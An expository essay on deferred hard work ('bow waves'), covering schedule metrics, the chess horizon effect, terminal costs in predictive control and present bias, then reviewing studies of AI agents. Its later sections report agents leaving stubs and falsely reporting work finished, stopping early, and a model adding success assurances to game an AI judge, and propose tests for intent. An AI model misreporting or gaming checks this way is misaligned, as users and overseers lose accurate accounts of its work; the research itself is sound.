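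A planning package also counts as one task, however much work it represents. If one of the 520 remaining tasks in the 1,000-task program is a planning package that the team finally breaks down into 80 tasks, 599 tasks remain, and the team needs to finish more than 37 a month instead of 32.5. But the baseline for the remaining months also grows, from 400 tasks to 479, so the to-complete index improves from 1.30 to 1.25. A reviewer who followed only the index would think the program had become slightly easier to finish.

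Ordinary tasks also differ in size. NDIA notes that a routine 5-hour task changes BEI as much as a complex 500-hour one. If the program's 480 finished tasks took 20 hours each and the remaining 520 will take 60, it has completed 48 percent of its tasks but less than a quarter of its hours. SPI accounts for size better because it weights tasks by budget, as long as the budgets are realistic. All the indexes count a task as finished when its owner reports it finished, so work with undiscovered errors counts in full.

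An average like the BEI can look healthy while the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the earliest possible finish, is running late. In NDIA's example, this happens to a program with a BEI of 1.07. NDIA recommends a separate index that compares the length of the remaining path with the time available. If the path has 160 days left and the program is 15 days behind, the index is (160 − 15) ÷ 160, or about 0.9. The index will be too high if those 160 days include a coarse package whose duration someone has shortened to protect the end date.

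Teams can raise some of these figures without doing more work. The team that forecast 37 finishes and achieved 29 could forecast only the 29 it was sure of, and its CEI would rise from 0.78 to 1.00. This is partly an improvement, because the forecast is now accurate, but it is harmful if the team could have finished the other eight tasks with some effort and no longer feels obliged to try. Those tasks should still appear in later months on the schedule rate chart, so a manager who checks the chart as well as CEI will see the deferred work growing. NDIA promotes CEI partly because people change their behavior to suit whatever they think counts as success, and it warns against manipulating the schedule to produce good metrics.

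Changing the baseline is more effective. In the ten-task month, BRI was 0.40 because the team finished four of the ten tasks that were due. If the managors had changed the baseline beforehand to move the six hard tasks to a later month, only four would have been due, and BRI would have been 1.00. Analysts can guard against this by keeping old baselines and calculating BRI against them too.

For tasks already under way, NDIA looks for delays before a date is missed by comparing how much of a task's time has passed with how much of the task is done. In its example, a design task has used 30 of its 40 days but is only 40 percent complete. Its owner agrees that ten days won't be enough and changes the remaining time to 30, which moves the design review from March 18 to April 15. That is still optimistic, because the first 40 percent took 30 days, and at the same pace the other 60 percent would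 take 45. The comparison doesn't work for a hard task that nobody has started, because there is no progress to compare with the time used.

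## Can a planner defer hard work without trying to hide it?

Schedule measures can show that a team keeps postponing its hard work, but not why. The team leaders in the liars' club were concealing problems. A planner with nothing to hide can leave the same record if it looks only a short way ahead, or if it gives today's effort more weight than later effort.

### The doomed bishop

A chess program can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it searches a few moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best score. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, described an error caused by stopping the search and called it the horizon effect. Other researchers had noticed such errors since the 1950s but hadn't named them.

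His thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), describes a position where White's bishop is trapped and Black can win it by advancing a pawn. The program, playing White, searches three half-moves, which cover its own move, Black's reply and its own next move. If it retreats the bishop at once, the search includes Black's pawn advance and shows that the bishop is lost. The program then tries other moves and finds a pawn push that attacks a Black knight. Black's best reply is to take the pawn, White then retreats the bishop, and the search ends before Black can advance the pawn that traps it. No capture wins the bishop in that final position, so the program scores the bishop as safe.

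White has given up a pawn for nothing, because the threat is still there on the next turn. Berliner expected the program to give up a rook for a bishop next. He had seen programs turn a comfortable lead into a hopeless position by going on like this for five or six moves. The program picks moves that push the loss past the third half-move because its scores leave out whatever happens after that, not because it is trying to hide the loss from anyone.

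Programmers had tried checking a promising line two half-moves further before accepting it. That exposes the threat to this bishop, but not a threat that takes two moves to carry out. Berliner concluded that moving the horizon wasn't enough and that programs needed a better way to score the positions where the search stops. Among other things, he suggested keeping a description of each threat the program had found and checking whether it had really gone away. In 1992 Tony Marsland, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, still listed these delaying moves as an unresolved defect.

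Berliner also described the opposite error, in which a program plays for a gain that won't last. In one position, White wants a knight on a central square, but a Black pawn can chase it away. The program first trades pawns and rooks so that the knight arrives on the last half-move of the search. The position gets a good score, although Black's next move drives the knight off. Similarly, a team can get credit at a design review for a demonstration it will have to redo a month later.

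### A planner that looks three steps ahead

Suppose a planner has 20 steps to solve a hard subproblem. Solving it carries a penalty of 10, and each step of delay carries a penalty of 1. At every step, the planner chooses the plan with the lowest total penalty over that step and the next two, carries out the first step of that plan, and plans again.

At step 1, solving the subproblem carries a penalty of 10, while waiting through all three steps in view carries a penalty of 3. The deadline is out of view, so the 3 includes nothing for the work itself, and the planner waits. It makes the same choice through step 17. At step 18 the deadline comes into view, and the remaining penalty is 10 for solving the subproblem now, 11 for waiting one step first, or 12 for waiting two. The planner solves it immediately, but it has already accumulated 17 for waiting, so the total is 27. A planner that could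 see all 20 steps would have solved the subproblem at step 1, for a total of 10.

Planning again at every step doesn't help, because each new view is as short as the last. A terminal cost, which is a charge for whatever is unfinished at the end of the planning horizon, helps. If the charge is 8, waiting comes to 3 + 8 = 11, and the planner solves the subproblem at step 1. Any charge above 7 has the same effect. The charge can be smaller if the planner looks further ahead. With eight steps in view, anything above 2 is enough, and with 11 steps in view, the planner needs no charge.

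A charge that is too low doesn't change when the planner does the work. If the charge is 6, waiting comes to 9, and the planner still waits until step 18. Something like this can happen in rolling-wave planning, where a planning package's budget serves as the terminal cost for postponed work. If a job would cost 10 now but is still budgeted at 6 later, postponing it looks like a saving to anyone who reads the plan. The library's unrevised estimate for its record transfer was probably too low in this way. In the President's budget, NNSA's costs beyond year five effectively had a terminal cost of nearly zero.

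A charge that is too high causes the opposite mistake. Suppose a new tool will arrive at step 5 and cut the cost of the subproblem to 4. Waiting for it costs 8, with 4 for the delay and 4 for the work, while doing the work at step 1 costs 10. A planner with a terminal cost of 10 would still do the work at step 1, which costs 2 more than waiting. The correct charge at the end of step 3 would be 5, with 1 for the remaining step of delay and 4 for the work.

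### Factories and robots

Factories that plan production a few weeks at a time have a similar problem. *Ending Inventory Valuation in Multiperiod Production Scheduling* describes plans that let stock run down to zero at the end of the horizon, because leftover stock costs money to make and store but earns nothing within the plan. Later the factory pays for extra machine setups or runs out of goods. The paper proposes giving leftover stock a value in the plan, which works like a terminal cost with the sign reversed. Planners need to know something about demand after the horizon to set this value well. Charles, Dauzère-Pérès and colleagues (2022) put limits on the final stock instead, including an overall minimum, and found that the end of the horizon then distorted the plans much less.

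Engineers use the three-step planner's routine, which they call model predictive control, to steer robots and run industrial plants. The controller plans several steps, carries out the first, and plans again. In *Safe Model Predictive Control Approach for Non-holonomic Mobile Robots* (2022), researchers varied how far ahead a robot's controller planned. Without a terminal cost, the controller was "short-sighted," and the planning distance considerably affected how well the robot followed its path. With a terminal cost that approximated the cost of all the remaining driving, the planning distance made little difference. When the researchers cut that terminal cost to a tenth, the robot behaved much as it had with none.

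Proofs exist for some of this. *Oracle-based economic predictive control* (2021) cites a proof that a controller with a terminal cost, but no rule about where a plan must end, reliably settles at its target from some region of starting points. Engineers can enlarge that region by lengthening the horizon or making the terminal cost heavier, the same two changes that help the three-step planner. But terminal costs are typically accurate only near the target, according to *Optimization Based Solutions for Control and State Estimation in Non-holonomic Mobile Robots* (2018), so designers usually also require each plan to end in the region where the terminal cost is accurate. Without a terminal cost or a rule about where plans end, stability depends mainly on a long enough horizon, and the proofs have to assume that the system can be steered to its target at a limited cost.

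Looking further ahead doesn't always work. *Model Predictive Control of Non-Holonomic Vehicles* (2022) examines vehicles that can't move sideways, such as cars, when the controller penalizes the squared distance from the target. However long the horizon, there can be a starting position from which the best plan is to stand still. Roughly, a car slightly to one side of its parking space has to drive away before it can get in, and the squared penalty makes that detour score worse than staying put. The remedy in this case is to use a different penalty.

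Choosing a terminal cost can be hard. *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (2026) proposes building it from a control policy that the engineers already have. Even a poor policy can be useful if someone adds up its cost. In the 20-step example, suppose the policy is to wait until step 20 and then solve the subproblem. From step 4 onward, its cost is 16 for waiting plus 10 for the work. The total of 26 is far more than the 7 needed to make the planner start at once.

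### Seeing the deadline and still waiting

People often put work off even when they can see all the way to the deadline. Economists commonly explain this by present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) begins with a story the economist George Akerlof told about himself. He had a package to send, which was a nuisance, and every day he had something more pressing to do and decided to send it the next day. A few months later, a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment.

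Suppose someone has the same job as the three-step planner, with weeks for steps, and counts this week's burden at 1.2 times its real size. Doing the job now feels like 12. Doing it next week feels like 11.2, which is 1.2 for this week's delay plus 10 for the work. So she decides to do it next week, and means it. The next week, the figures are the same and she makes the same decision. She does the job in week 20, when she can't put it off again, and her total burden is 19 + 10 = 29. That is 2 more than the total for the planner that couldn't see the deadline.

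In general, if today's costs have a weight of *b*, the job costs *c* and a week's delay costs *x*, she waits whenever (*b* − 1)*c* is greater than *bx*. Here the two sides are 2 and 1.2, so she waits. She would do the job at once if *b* were 1.1, if each week of delay cost 2, or if the job cost less than 6. A person like this therefore finishes small jobs promptly and keeps postponing the large one, which looks like steady progress to anyone watching.

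Kleinberg and Oren turn such stories into a graph in which each point is a state of progress and each arrow is a step that takes some effort. At every point, the agent picks the route to the goal that seems to take the least effort, takes one step, and chooses again. In one of their examples, which has a small bow wave, a student has three weeks to do two projects. A week with no project takes 1 unit of effort, a week with one project takes 4, and a week with both takes 9. Passing the course is worth 16 on the same scale, and she counts all effort and reward after the current week at half their value.

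The student does nothing in week one. In week two, doing one project now and the other in week three would feel like 4 + 2 = 6, while leaving both for week three would feel like 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she waits. In week three, doing both projects feels like 9 and the reward, which still counts as later, feels like 8, so she drops the course. If the instructor had made the first project due by the end of week two, she would have finished both.

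The effort wasted by waiting can also grow much faster. Suppose delay adds no effort of its own, but the job takes 10 percent more effort every week. Someone with a weight of 1.2 keeps waiting, because 10 units of effort today feel like 12, which is more than the 11 the job will take next week. After 20 weeks, a job that would have taken 10 units takes about 67. Kleinberg and Oren prove that when the waste grows exponentially with the size of the graph, the graph must contain a large copy of Akerlof's situation, a long chain of points with a separate path from each to the goal, so a project with few chances to postpone can't go wrong in this way.

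The proofs assume that the agent knows all the costs and that nothing unexpected happens. They also assume that the agent gives extra weight only to the current step and never realizes that it will do the same at the next one. The assumption of known costs is the hardest to accept for large programs, since managers often don't know what the hard work will cost.

Present bias also doesn't easily explain why someone would postpone work that she knows will become much more expensive. Managers who believed the Webb panel's multiplier of two to three would have to weigh this year's costs more than twice as heavily as next year's for postponing to look attractive. Webb's annual budget limits are a simpler explanation.

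### Projects that people start and don't finish

Present bias can also stop people partway through a project. In *Procrastination on long-term projects*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2008) found that people are most likely to start and not finish when the later stages take more effort than the earlier ones. Their 2002 working paper of the same title models a project with two stages, whose benefits begin only after the second. The paper mentions a job that takes 12 hours when a person can work at most 8 hours a day.

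Suppose the finished job is worth 1.4 hours of effort for every day the worker has it, and an hour of work today feels to her like 1.2 hours of work later. Putting off a stage until tomorrow saves her a fifth of its hours in felt effort but loses one day's benefit, so she will keep putting off any stage that takes more than 7 hours. If the job is split into two 6-hour stages, she finishes it. If an 8-hour stage comes before a 4-hour one, she never starts. If the 4-hour stage comes first, she does it but never does the 8-hour stage, which is the worst outcome because she has worked for nothing.

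If she can divide the hours as she likes, she will choose 4 and then 8, since that leaves as much as possible for tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that this freedom makes such people more likely to start a project and less likely to complete it. A team in rolling-wave planning has a similar freedom each time it decides which work to detail next. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that, in an extreme case, someone might put in 1,000 days of moderate effort and still not do the one hard day at the end. People with several projects may also start new ones before finishing old ones, and so accumulate half-done work.

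These results apply to people who are completely unaware of their bias. The model has no deadline, its costs and benefits never change, and apart from the bias people barely discount the future. O'Donoghue and Rabin say that in real life a deadline or a change in costs may end the delay. Freedom to divide the hours can even help if people get less done per hour as the day goes on, because an even split then becomes more attractive.

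The models describe one person, but a large program's successive managers could behave in much the same way if each gives extra weight to costs during their own time in the job. None of them would need to be a procrastinator in private life. Economists first used this way of weighting the present to study generations, each of which cares most about itself.

### When a promise or a deadline helps

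People who know about their bias do much better. In the 20-week example, such a person can reason backward from the deadline. In week 19 she would rather wait one more week. In week 18 she would expect to wait two weeks, which feels like 12.2, so she would do the job then, at 12. The same reasoning applies to every even-numbered week back to week 2, so she does the job in week 2, at 11.

Knowing about the bias doesn't help a planner who badly underestimates it. If she thinks her weight is only 1.05, she expects to do the job promptly next week, and she incurs the full 29. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) proves that agents who underestimate their bias can do as badly as those who don't know about it, while those who overestimate it have bounded losses. When the goal is to collect rewards, even fully aware agents can do very badly, though commitment devices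 greatly reduce the worst losses.

A remedy for a short horizon may do nothing for present bias. These are the total costs of the 20-step job under several changes, assuming that the person with present bias is unaware of it:

| Change | Planner that looks three steps ahead | Person who weights today's costs by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 29 |
| All 20 steps in view | 10 | 29 |
| Terminal cost of 8 | 10 | 29 |
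| Imposed deadline at step 5 | 12 | 14 |
| Offer of a binding promise to act at step 2 | 27 (refuses) | 11 (accepts) |

The person accepts the promise because she already plans to act in week 2, though she sees no reason to pay for it. Without it, replanning each week hurts her because she keeps replacing a fairly good plan. The three-step planner refuses the promise because, over the three steps it considers, keeping it would cost 11 and waiting costs 3. Someone else has to impose the deadline or the terminal cost. The table also suggests that letting a planner look further ahead, and checking whether it starts sooner, could help tell the two causes apart in a person or an AI agent.

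Taking choices away can backfire. In another of Kleinberg and Oren's graphs, the agent starts only because it expects to take a route that it later finds too demanding, and it then reaches the goal by another route. If somebody removes the first route, the agent never starts. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024) studies which choices a second party could remove so that the agent completes certain tasks on the way to its goal.

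Waiting can also be the right choice. In Rabin and O'Donoghue's *Incentives for Procrastinators*, a task is more burdensome at some times than at others, and it is efficient to wait when the burden is high. A manager who knows how the burden tends to vary can design incentives that get the timing right. If only the worker knows this, the manager often can't get procrastinators to time the work efficiently, and the best remaining scheme typically punishes delay more heavily the longer it lasts.

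## Do AI agents defer hard subproblems?

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Most agents today use a large language model to choose each step. Such an agent could postpone hard work because it plans only a short way ahead, as the three-step planner did. Like a contractor, it also writes reports that people rely on.

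Suppose the library hands its catalogue project to an AI agent, which soon discovers the three incompatible record formats. The agent could then:

- try to transfer the records and fail;
- leave a stub, which is code that merely stands in for the real thing, and tell the library that somebody still has to write the transfer;
- leave the same stub and report that the catalogue is finished;
- write a plan with a dozen detailed steps for the search page and a single late step that reads "migrate loan records."

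Only the last two behaviors match a bow wave. An agent that tries and fails has at least exposed the problem, and a library that knows about the stub can set aside time and money for it. If the agent reports the stub as finished work, the transfer drops out of the plan, as it did when the team narrowed its milestone. The one-line step keeps the transfer in the plan, but nobody has checked how much work it involves. Many tests of agents record only whether the whole task succeeded, so their scores don't distinguish between these behaviors.

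### Placeholders in plain sight

Programmers call known shortcomings in their code technical debt, and they often admit to it in comments. *TODO* (2026) classifies 81 such comments that mention a generative AI tool. In 17, the developer noted that a required feature was missing or incomplete, and in another 17 the developer had put off testing. One reads "TODO: test this Copilot generated code." Because developers rather than agents wrote these comments, they don't show how often agents leave stubs, and nobody seems to have published a rate.

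Formal mathematics makes placeholders easy to find. Lean, a program that checks proofs, lets users write "sorry" where a proof is missing and still accepts the rest of the file. *MechMath* (2026) describes a system built around this feature. When part of a proof fails, the system replaces that part with "sorry" and tries to prove it separately as a new theorem. Readers can count the remaining gaps, but the count doesn't show how hard each one is to fill.

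Agents' admissions of unfinished work also seem reliable, though the evidence comes from a small number of reports. *AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then compared their final reports with the records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

### Work that agents report as finished

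The best evidence on false reports in ordinary use comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found that 162 (37 percent) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support. The problems included misdescribed observations and faulty technical explanations as well as unfinished work.

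They also collected 339 claims that agents had corrected or withdrawn after a user challenged them, and 69 percent of these overstated the success of the work. In one case, an agent said it had fixed a program that was failing because its database tables were missing. The user restarted the program and got the same errors, because the agent's new code threw away every instruction for creating a table that began with a comment, and all of them did. Overstated success may make up a smaller share of the false claims that nobody challenges, since users are especially likely to notice when a program still doesn't work.

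When an agent wrongly reports that work is complete, somebody has to deal with the missing work later. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which draws on 20,574 real sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to recheck a feature item by item. The agent reported that all ten items were in place, but the developer immediately hit an error because the database lacked a column. On average, disputes over such claims took 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time. That is a small amount of extra work, though a developer who never challenged the claim might face more.

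Researchers can check the result of a simulated task directly. AppWorld is a set of simulated phone and web apps in which agents do errands and then record "success" or "fail" in a database. Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that agents recorded success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs, or 76 percent. Because the sample includes only failed runs, the figure doesn't show how often a claim of success is false. Advani also had to leave out two agent designs that recorded success every time they finished, regardless of the result.

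*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) measured how often AI agents falsely claim to have completed a case. It used 47 simulated cases based on the real work of patient advocates, who help people get the care a clinician has recommended. To get a patient a walker, for example, an agent has to find out which insurance plan pays, obtain a prescription and order from a supplier. The researchers ran 14 models three times on each case. Agents clearly claimed to have completed the case in 717 final summaries, and 233 of those claims (32 percent) were false. The rate ranged from 12 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 70 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

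False claims of completion are therefore common, but these studies didn't record whether the missing work was the hard part of the task. An agent that forgets an easy form and reports the case closed has made a false claim without deferring anything difficult.

### Agents that stop early

Agents also often stop while they still have time and tools to continue. Vasudevan and colleagues' agents missed at least one required outcome in 1,053 runs. Of these, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished, and 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. In 97 percent of the early finishes, the agent had already started the job by carrying out at least one actual operation, such as placing an order.

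As tasks grow, failing agents more often submit a final answer with most of the work undone and most of their tool allowance unused. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) had five models run simulated businesses in fields such as finance, logistics and manufacturing. They measured task size by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that a successful reference run exchanged with the tools. Among failed runs on the smallest tasks in which the agent submitted a final answer, 2.4 percent had completed less than a quarter of the goals and still had more than half of the tool allowance left. On the largest tasks, which were about 16 times the size, the share was 54.0 percent.

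The allowance was at most about one and a half times the number of calls in the reference run. An agent with more than half its allowance left had therefore made fewer than three-quarters as many calls as the reference run. It might have found a quicker method, but with less than a quarter of the goals complete, it had more likely just stopped.

On other tasks, agents mostly run out of time. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives agents 90 minutes for long command-line tasks. In 518 of 660 unresolved runs, the agent was still working when time ran out. *Termination Lag* (2026) describes coding agents that keep working after they have a correct solution. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, one model reached its goal in 399 attempts but failed to report it in 201 of them. Avoiding hard work would not explain why an agent misses its own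 successes. Errors in both directions suggest that many agents are bad at judging whether they have finished.

The early stop that most resembles a bow wave is a single case in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026). Qwen3.7-Max was given a research project, wrote a hypothesis, explained what would disprove it, and ended the run after about 65 seconds without starting an experiment. It had completed the easy stage and left all the hard work. But it did so openly, saying exactly which stage it had finished and that it was ready for the next instruction. It may simply have misunderstood who was supposed to start the next stage.

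### Proofs with one hard lemma

In automated theorem proving, a plan's difficulty can be concentrated in one step. A language model splits a theorem into lemmas, smaller results that together prove it, and a prover works on each lemma. A bad split can contain several trivial lemmas and one as hard as the theorem.

Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and a prover gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. On average, it will complete the whole proof once in 1,024 attempts. If a planner splits the proof into two lemmas of five steps, each lemma takes 32 attempts on average, for a total of 64. If one lemma has a single step and the other has nine, the total is 2 + 512 = 514. After the first two attempts, the prover would typically have proved half the lemmas and done less than half a percent of the work.

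*Prover Agent* (2025) proves that, under similar assumptions, a fixed number of lemmas works best when they are roughly equal in difficulty. Real steps interfere with one another, so the savings will usually differ from this calculation.

Designers of these systems guard in several ways against plans that leave too much of the difficulty in one step. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) has a language model check beforehand that no step looks disproportionately difficult. The model judges how hard each step will be to write in Lean, because simple mathematics can be awkward to formalize. The instructions in *ProofCompass* (2025) forbid choosing a lemma that just restates the theorem's conclusion. The planner in *ShannonProver* (2026), a system for cryptographic proofs, may not pass the final theorem to the program that proves lemmas. *Planning to Hammer* (2026) compares possible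 splits by the estimated difficulty of their parts. In one example, the theorem combines four definitions, and each lemma in the chosen split uses only one or two of them.

These precautions suggest that designers have met the problem or expect to, but no one seems to have counted how often a model proposes a lemma as hard as the theorem. A lopsided split can still be useful, since clearing away the routine parts can help a mathematician see the real difficulty. It misleads people when they count the hard lemma as just one task among six.

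### Choosing one step at a time

An agent might end up with a lopsided plan because it chooses each step for its immediate appeal. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues examine agents that score every available action and take the highest. They prove that this rule can do arbitrarily badly, because whenever it prefers action A to action B, there is a possible task in which A leads to nothing and B leads to a reward of any size. Keeping several high-scoring paths instead of one doesn't solve this, because the best path may rank just below the ones the agent keeps. Looking even one step ahead solves some tasks on which every rule of this kind fails.

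The researchers also ran experiments, mainly with a small 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B. The agent answered questions by following links through a database of facts, and the researchers made sure a route to the answer existed. Some first steps were traps that scored well but led somewhere unhelpful. Agents that chose by score often took these steps, while agents that simulated a few steps ahead took them much less often. The first choice accounted for most of the difference between the methods, since they all did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step and all failed when the researchers forced a trap.

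The proofs apply to a rule that scores one step at a time, but current models can think through a whole task before acting. An agent caught in one of these traps has also chosen a wrong step, whereas an agent that defers hard work can still do it later with more effort. The study therefore shows that an agent choosing step by step can ignore delayed consequences, as Berliner's chess programs did, but not that agents leave hard subproblems until last.

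*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing deferral. The experiment used ALFWorld, a simulated household where a model gives text commands. In one task, the model has to put a heated mug on a side table. If it is standing at the table with a cold mug, it can put the mug down in one action, or walk to the microwave, heat the mug and come back.

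The researchers collected 116 moments like this and asked six models what to do next. One of them, JEV, is a commercial model that chooses from a list and gives each option a probability. It gave 63.8 percent to the easy placement and 14.6 percent to the steps toward heating or whatever else had to come first. When the researchers removed the placement from the goal, leaving only the task of heating the mug, JEV gave 77.6 percent to the necessary steps and 2.5 percent to the placement. The other five models shifted in the same direction, so they could identify the necessary step but were less likely to choose it when the goal also included something easier.

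Reminding the models to consider dependencies between requirements barely helped, changing success rates by between −2.8 and +5.2 percent. A worked example about a mug helped some models more, raising one model's success rate from 41.7 to 58.3 percent, but it lowered another's from 89.7 to 85.3 percent.

This is good evidence that some models pursue an easy subgoal too soon. However, heating a mug takes longer than putting it down but isn't much harder. The three general-purpose models in the experiment also had their reasoning turned off, so we don't know whether they would make the same mistake with it on.

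Agents that plan one step at a time are not always less accurate than agents that plan the whole task in advance. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on about 3,000 questions that required looking things up, such as whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. Some agents planned one tool call at a time, and others planned every call at the start and planned again only when a call failed. Across four models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the two approaches were about equally accurate, but full planning used a third to a half as many tokens.

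This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because their better-performing agents simulated the consequences of their choices, which writing down a full plan doesn't require. The look-up questions were also well defined, and a bad call often produced an immediate error that prompted the agent to plan again. Postponed work produces no such error until late. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) take the result as a challenge to using step-by-step planning by default. They add that researchers still need a cleaner test of whether full plans work best in predictable settings.

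### Ability, training, context or intent?

An agent may leave the hard part undone because it can't do it, because its training rewarded visible progress, because it has lost track of the task, or because it intends to mislead. All four causes can produce the same final report, so a useful experiment changes one and holds the others fixed.

Limited ability explains much of the unfinished work. Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each patient's case. The share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8 to 91.5 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0 to 97.2 percent for Muse Spark 1.2. Without the route, Gemini stopped before the action limit in all 87 of its incomplete runs. The route shouldn't have helped this much if Gemini had been unwilling to do long jobs. But the route also showed Gemini everything it still had to do, so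 we can't tell whether it had been unable to find the next step or had wrongly believed there wasn't one.

Training can make an agent stop early. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes a web agent trained on exercises that each involved only one or two basic skills. After this training, its median run on a set of longer tasks fell from 40 steps to 8. When the researchers repeated the training without the final "done" step of each exercise, the agent used all 40 of its allowed actions in 96 percent of runs. It succeeded in 22.5 percent of tasks, compared with 20.3 percent for the agent that stopped early, a difference small enough to be chance. Early stopping was therefore not the main reason for the failures.

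That experiment covers short exercises and doesn't address rewards for visible progress. Yang and colleagues point to a worrying case in which a model that learned to simulate the output of an agent's tools started adding assurances of success. This raised its scores from an AI judge without making the simulation more accurate. But when Liu, Zhu and colleagues trained a small model in ALFWorld with JEV scoring every action, the result depended on what they asked JEV. When they asked whether each action had helped, after JEV had seen the whole run, the trained model succeeded in 82.9 percent of tasks, compared with 72.8 percent when only the final outcome was rewarded. When they asked instead whether the task would succeed, the figure was 69.3 percent. Rewarding intermediate steps therefore doesn't have to teach a model to prefer easy ones, at least when the judge can see how the run ended.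 The researchers didn't test a reward for each finished part, which is the kind most likely to encourage a bow wave.

Limited context can make agents lose track of what they have done. A language model can process only so much text at once, so software often summarizes the earlier part of a long run. During one training campaign described in *T1* (2026), 98.3 percent of attempts at a full summary failed. The agents repeated work they had already finished, and their average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Limited context also led Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) to keep their agent's memory switched on in every version they compared in *OneDayAgent*, because the agent couldn't complete its tasks without it.

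Lost context is a weaker explanation for the early stops in the patient cases. Many agents stopped too soon even though the software gave them an updated file of the facts, documents and results so far after every action.

A long history can also lower a model's accuracy even when the history is complete. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total. The models had the plan and all the facts, but even the best of one group made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. The researchers then edited the record of earlier answers. With a completely correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which they attribute to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the record, except in models that reasoned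 before answering. An agent that makes early mistakes on a hard subproblem may therefore do worse as it continues, without having decided to avoid the work.

Intent is the hardest explanation to test. We would need evidence that an agent knew the work was missing, reported otherwise, and did so more often when it had something to gain. One case from *AgentSWE* partly meets the first condition. A judge reported that none of the citations matched in a web-research agent built by a Qwen model. One round later, the model described the agent as complete, with every citation working. The model had received the relevant information, but we don't know whether it ignored, misread or concealed it.

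Other evidence suggests honest misjudgment. *BAGEN* (2026) asked models during a puzzle game whether they could still finish within their budget. In runs that later failed, the models answered yes more than 70 percent of the time, even after using 60 percent of the budget. This resembles the engineer who expects to fix a fault by Friday, although a model hiding its trouble would also answer yes.

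*Done, But Not Sure* has the same difficulty. Some of its agents reported success after making no progress. An agent might have misjudged its situation, or it might usually end a run by reporting success, and the data couldn't distinguish the two. Limited ability, including limited ability to tell when a job is done, is the explanation with the strongest experimental support so far. All of these results could occur without intent, but false reports alone can't rule it out.

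### One hard part among ten

A more direct test would give an agent a job with ten parts, one of them hard. Researchers would first try each part on the agent separately, and might keep nine that it completes almost every time and one that it completes about half the time with much more effort. The hard part has to be possible, or the test would only measure failure. The parts should also be independent, so that the agent can do them in any order. The researchers should shuffle the list, because an agent might just work from top to bottom.

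They would then record four things:

- **Position:** where the hard part comes in the order of work. A random order gives an average position of 5.5, and over 100 runs chance would rarely move that average by more than about 0.6.
- **Level of detail:** how many specific steps the plan gives to the hard part, compared with the easy ones.
- **Share of effort:** how many of the agent's actions go to the hard part, compared with what it needed when it worked on that part alone.
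- **Mention in reports:** whether the agent says that the hard part is unfinished, says that it is done, or leaves it out.

The agent would do the job under two scoring rules, one that gives a point for each finished part and one that gives credit only if the finished product works. If the agent does the hard part later under the first rule than under the second, it is responding to the reward for visible progress. This wouldn't necessarily be a fault, because it is sensible to aim for the nine easy points when time is short. A bow wave would also require a vague plan for the hard part or a report that conceals it.

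With further changes, researchers could compare the four explanations:

| Explanation | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited ability | Give the agent a verified method for the hard part | It now finishes the hard part |
| Training | Compare copies of a model trained on partial credit and on finished results | The first copy postpones the hard part more, under the same instructions |
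| Limited context | Keep the list of parts and their status in view | The agent forgets the hard part less often |
| Intent | Tell the agent whether anyone will check its report | It hides the missing part more when it expects no check |

The last result would need support from the agent's working notes, since an agent that expects a check may simply take more care.

Nobody seems to have published this test. Liu, Zhu and colleagues varied whether an easier goal was present, but their tasks had a required order, and they didn't compare plans or reports. *SkillHorizon* covers 5,250 runs with many separate goals. Its researchers could use their existing records to estimate how hard each goal is from how often the other models complete it, then check whether an agent left the hard goals until last when it could have started them sooner.

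## When should hard work come first, and what enforces it?

An agent or a manager may be planning sensibly by leaving the hard part of a job until last. A better tool may arrive next month, or the customer may drop the hard part. The usual remedies for bow waves all push people to do hard work earlier, or at least to find out about it earlier, and they can do harm where waiting was the right choice.

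### Reasons to wait

Some decisions are bad because people make them too soon. In one case, the specification for an editing program required a button on the window for every operation. The buttons left too little room to view or edit anything, but the developer couldn't move them into menus because the specification had already fixed the layout.

That example comes from Barry Boehm, a software engineer who developed his ideas at the aerospace company TRW. His *Spiral Development* (2000) also describes a much more expensive one. In the early 1980s, TRW agreed to build an information system for more than a thousand users at a large government organization. The contract required a response time of less than one second. After the two sides had written 2,000 pages of requirements, the designers found that only a highly customized system with more than 25 computers could meet that limit, at a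 cost of nearly $100 million. TRW and the customer then built a prototype and learned that a four-second response would satisfy users 90 percent of the time. A system with that response time would cost $30 million.

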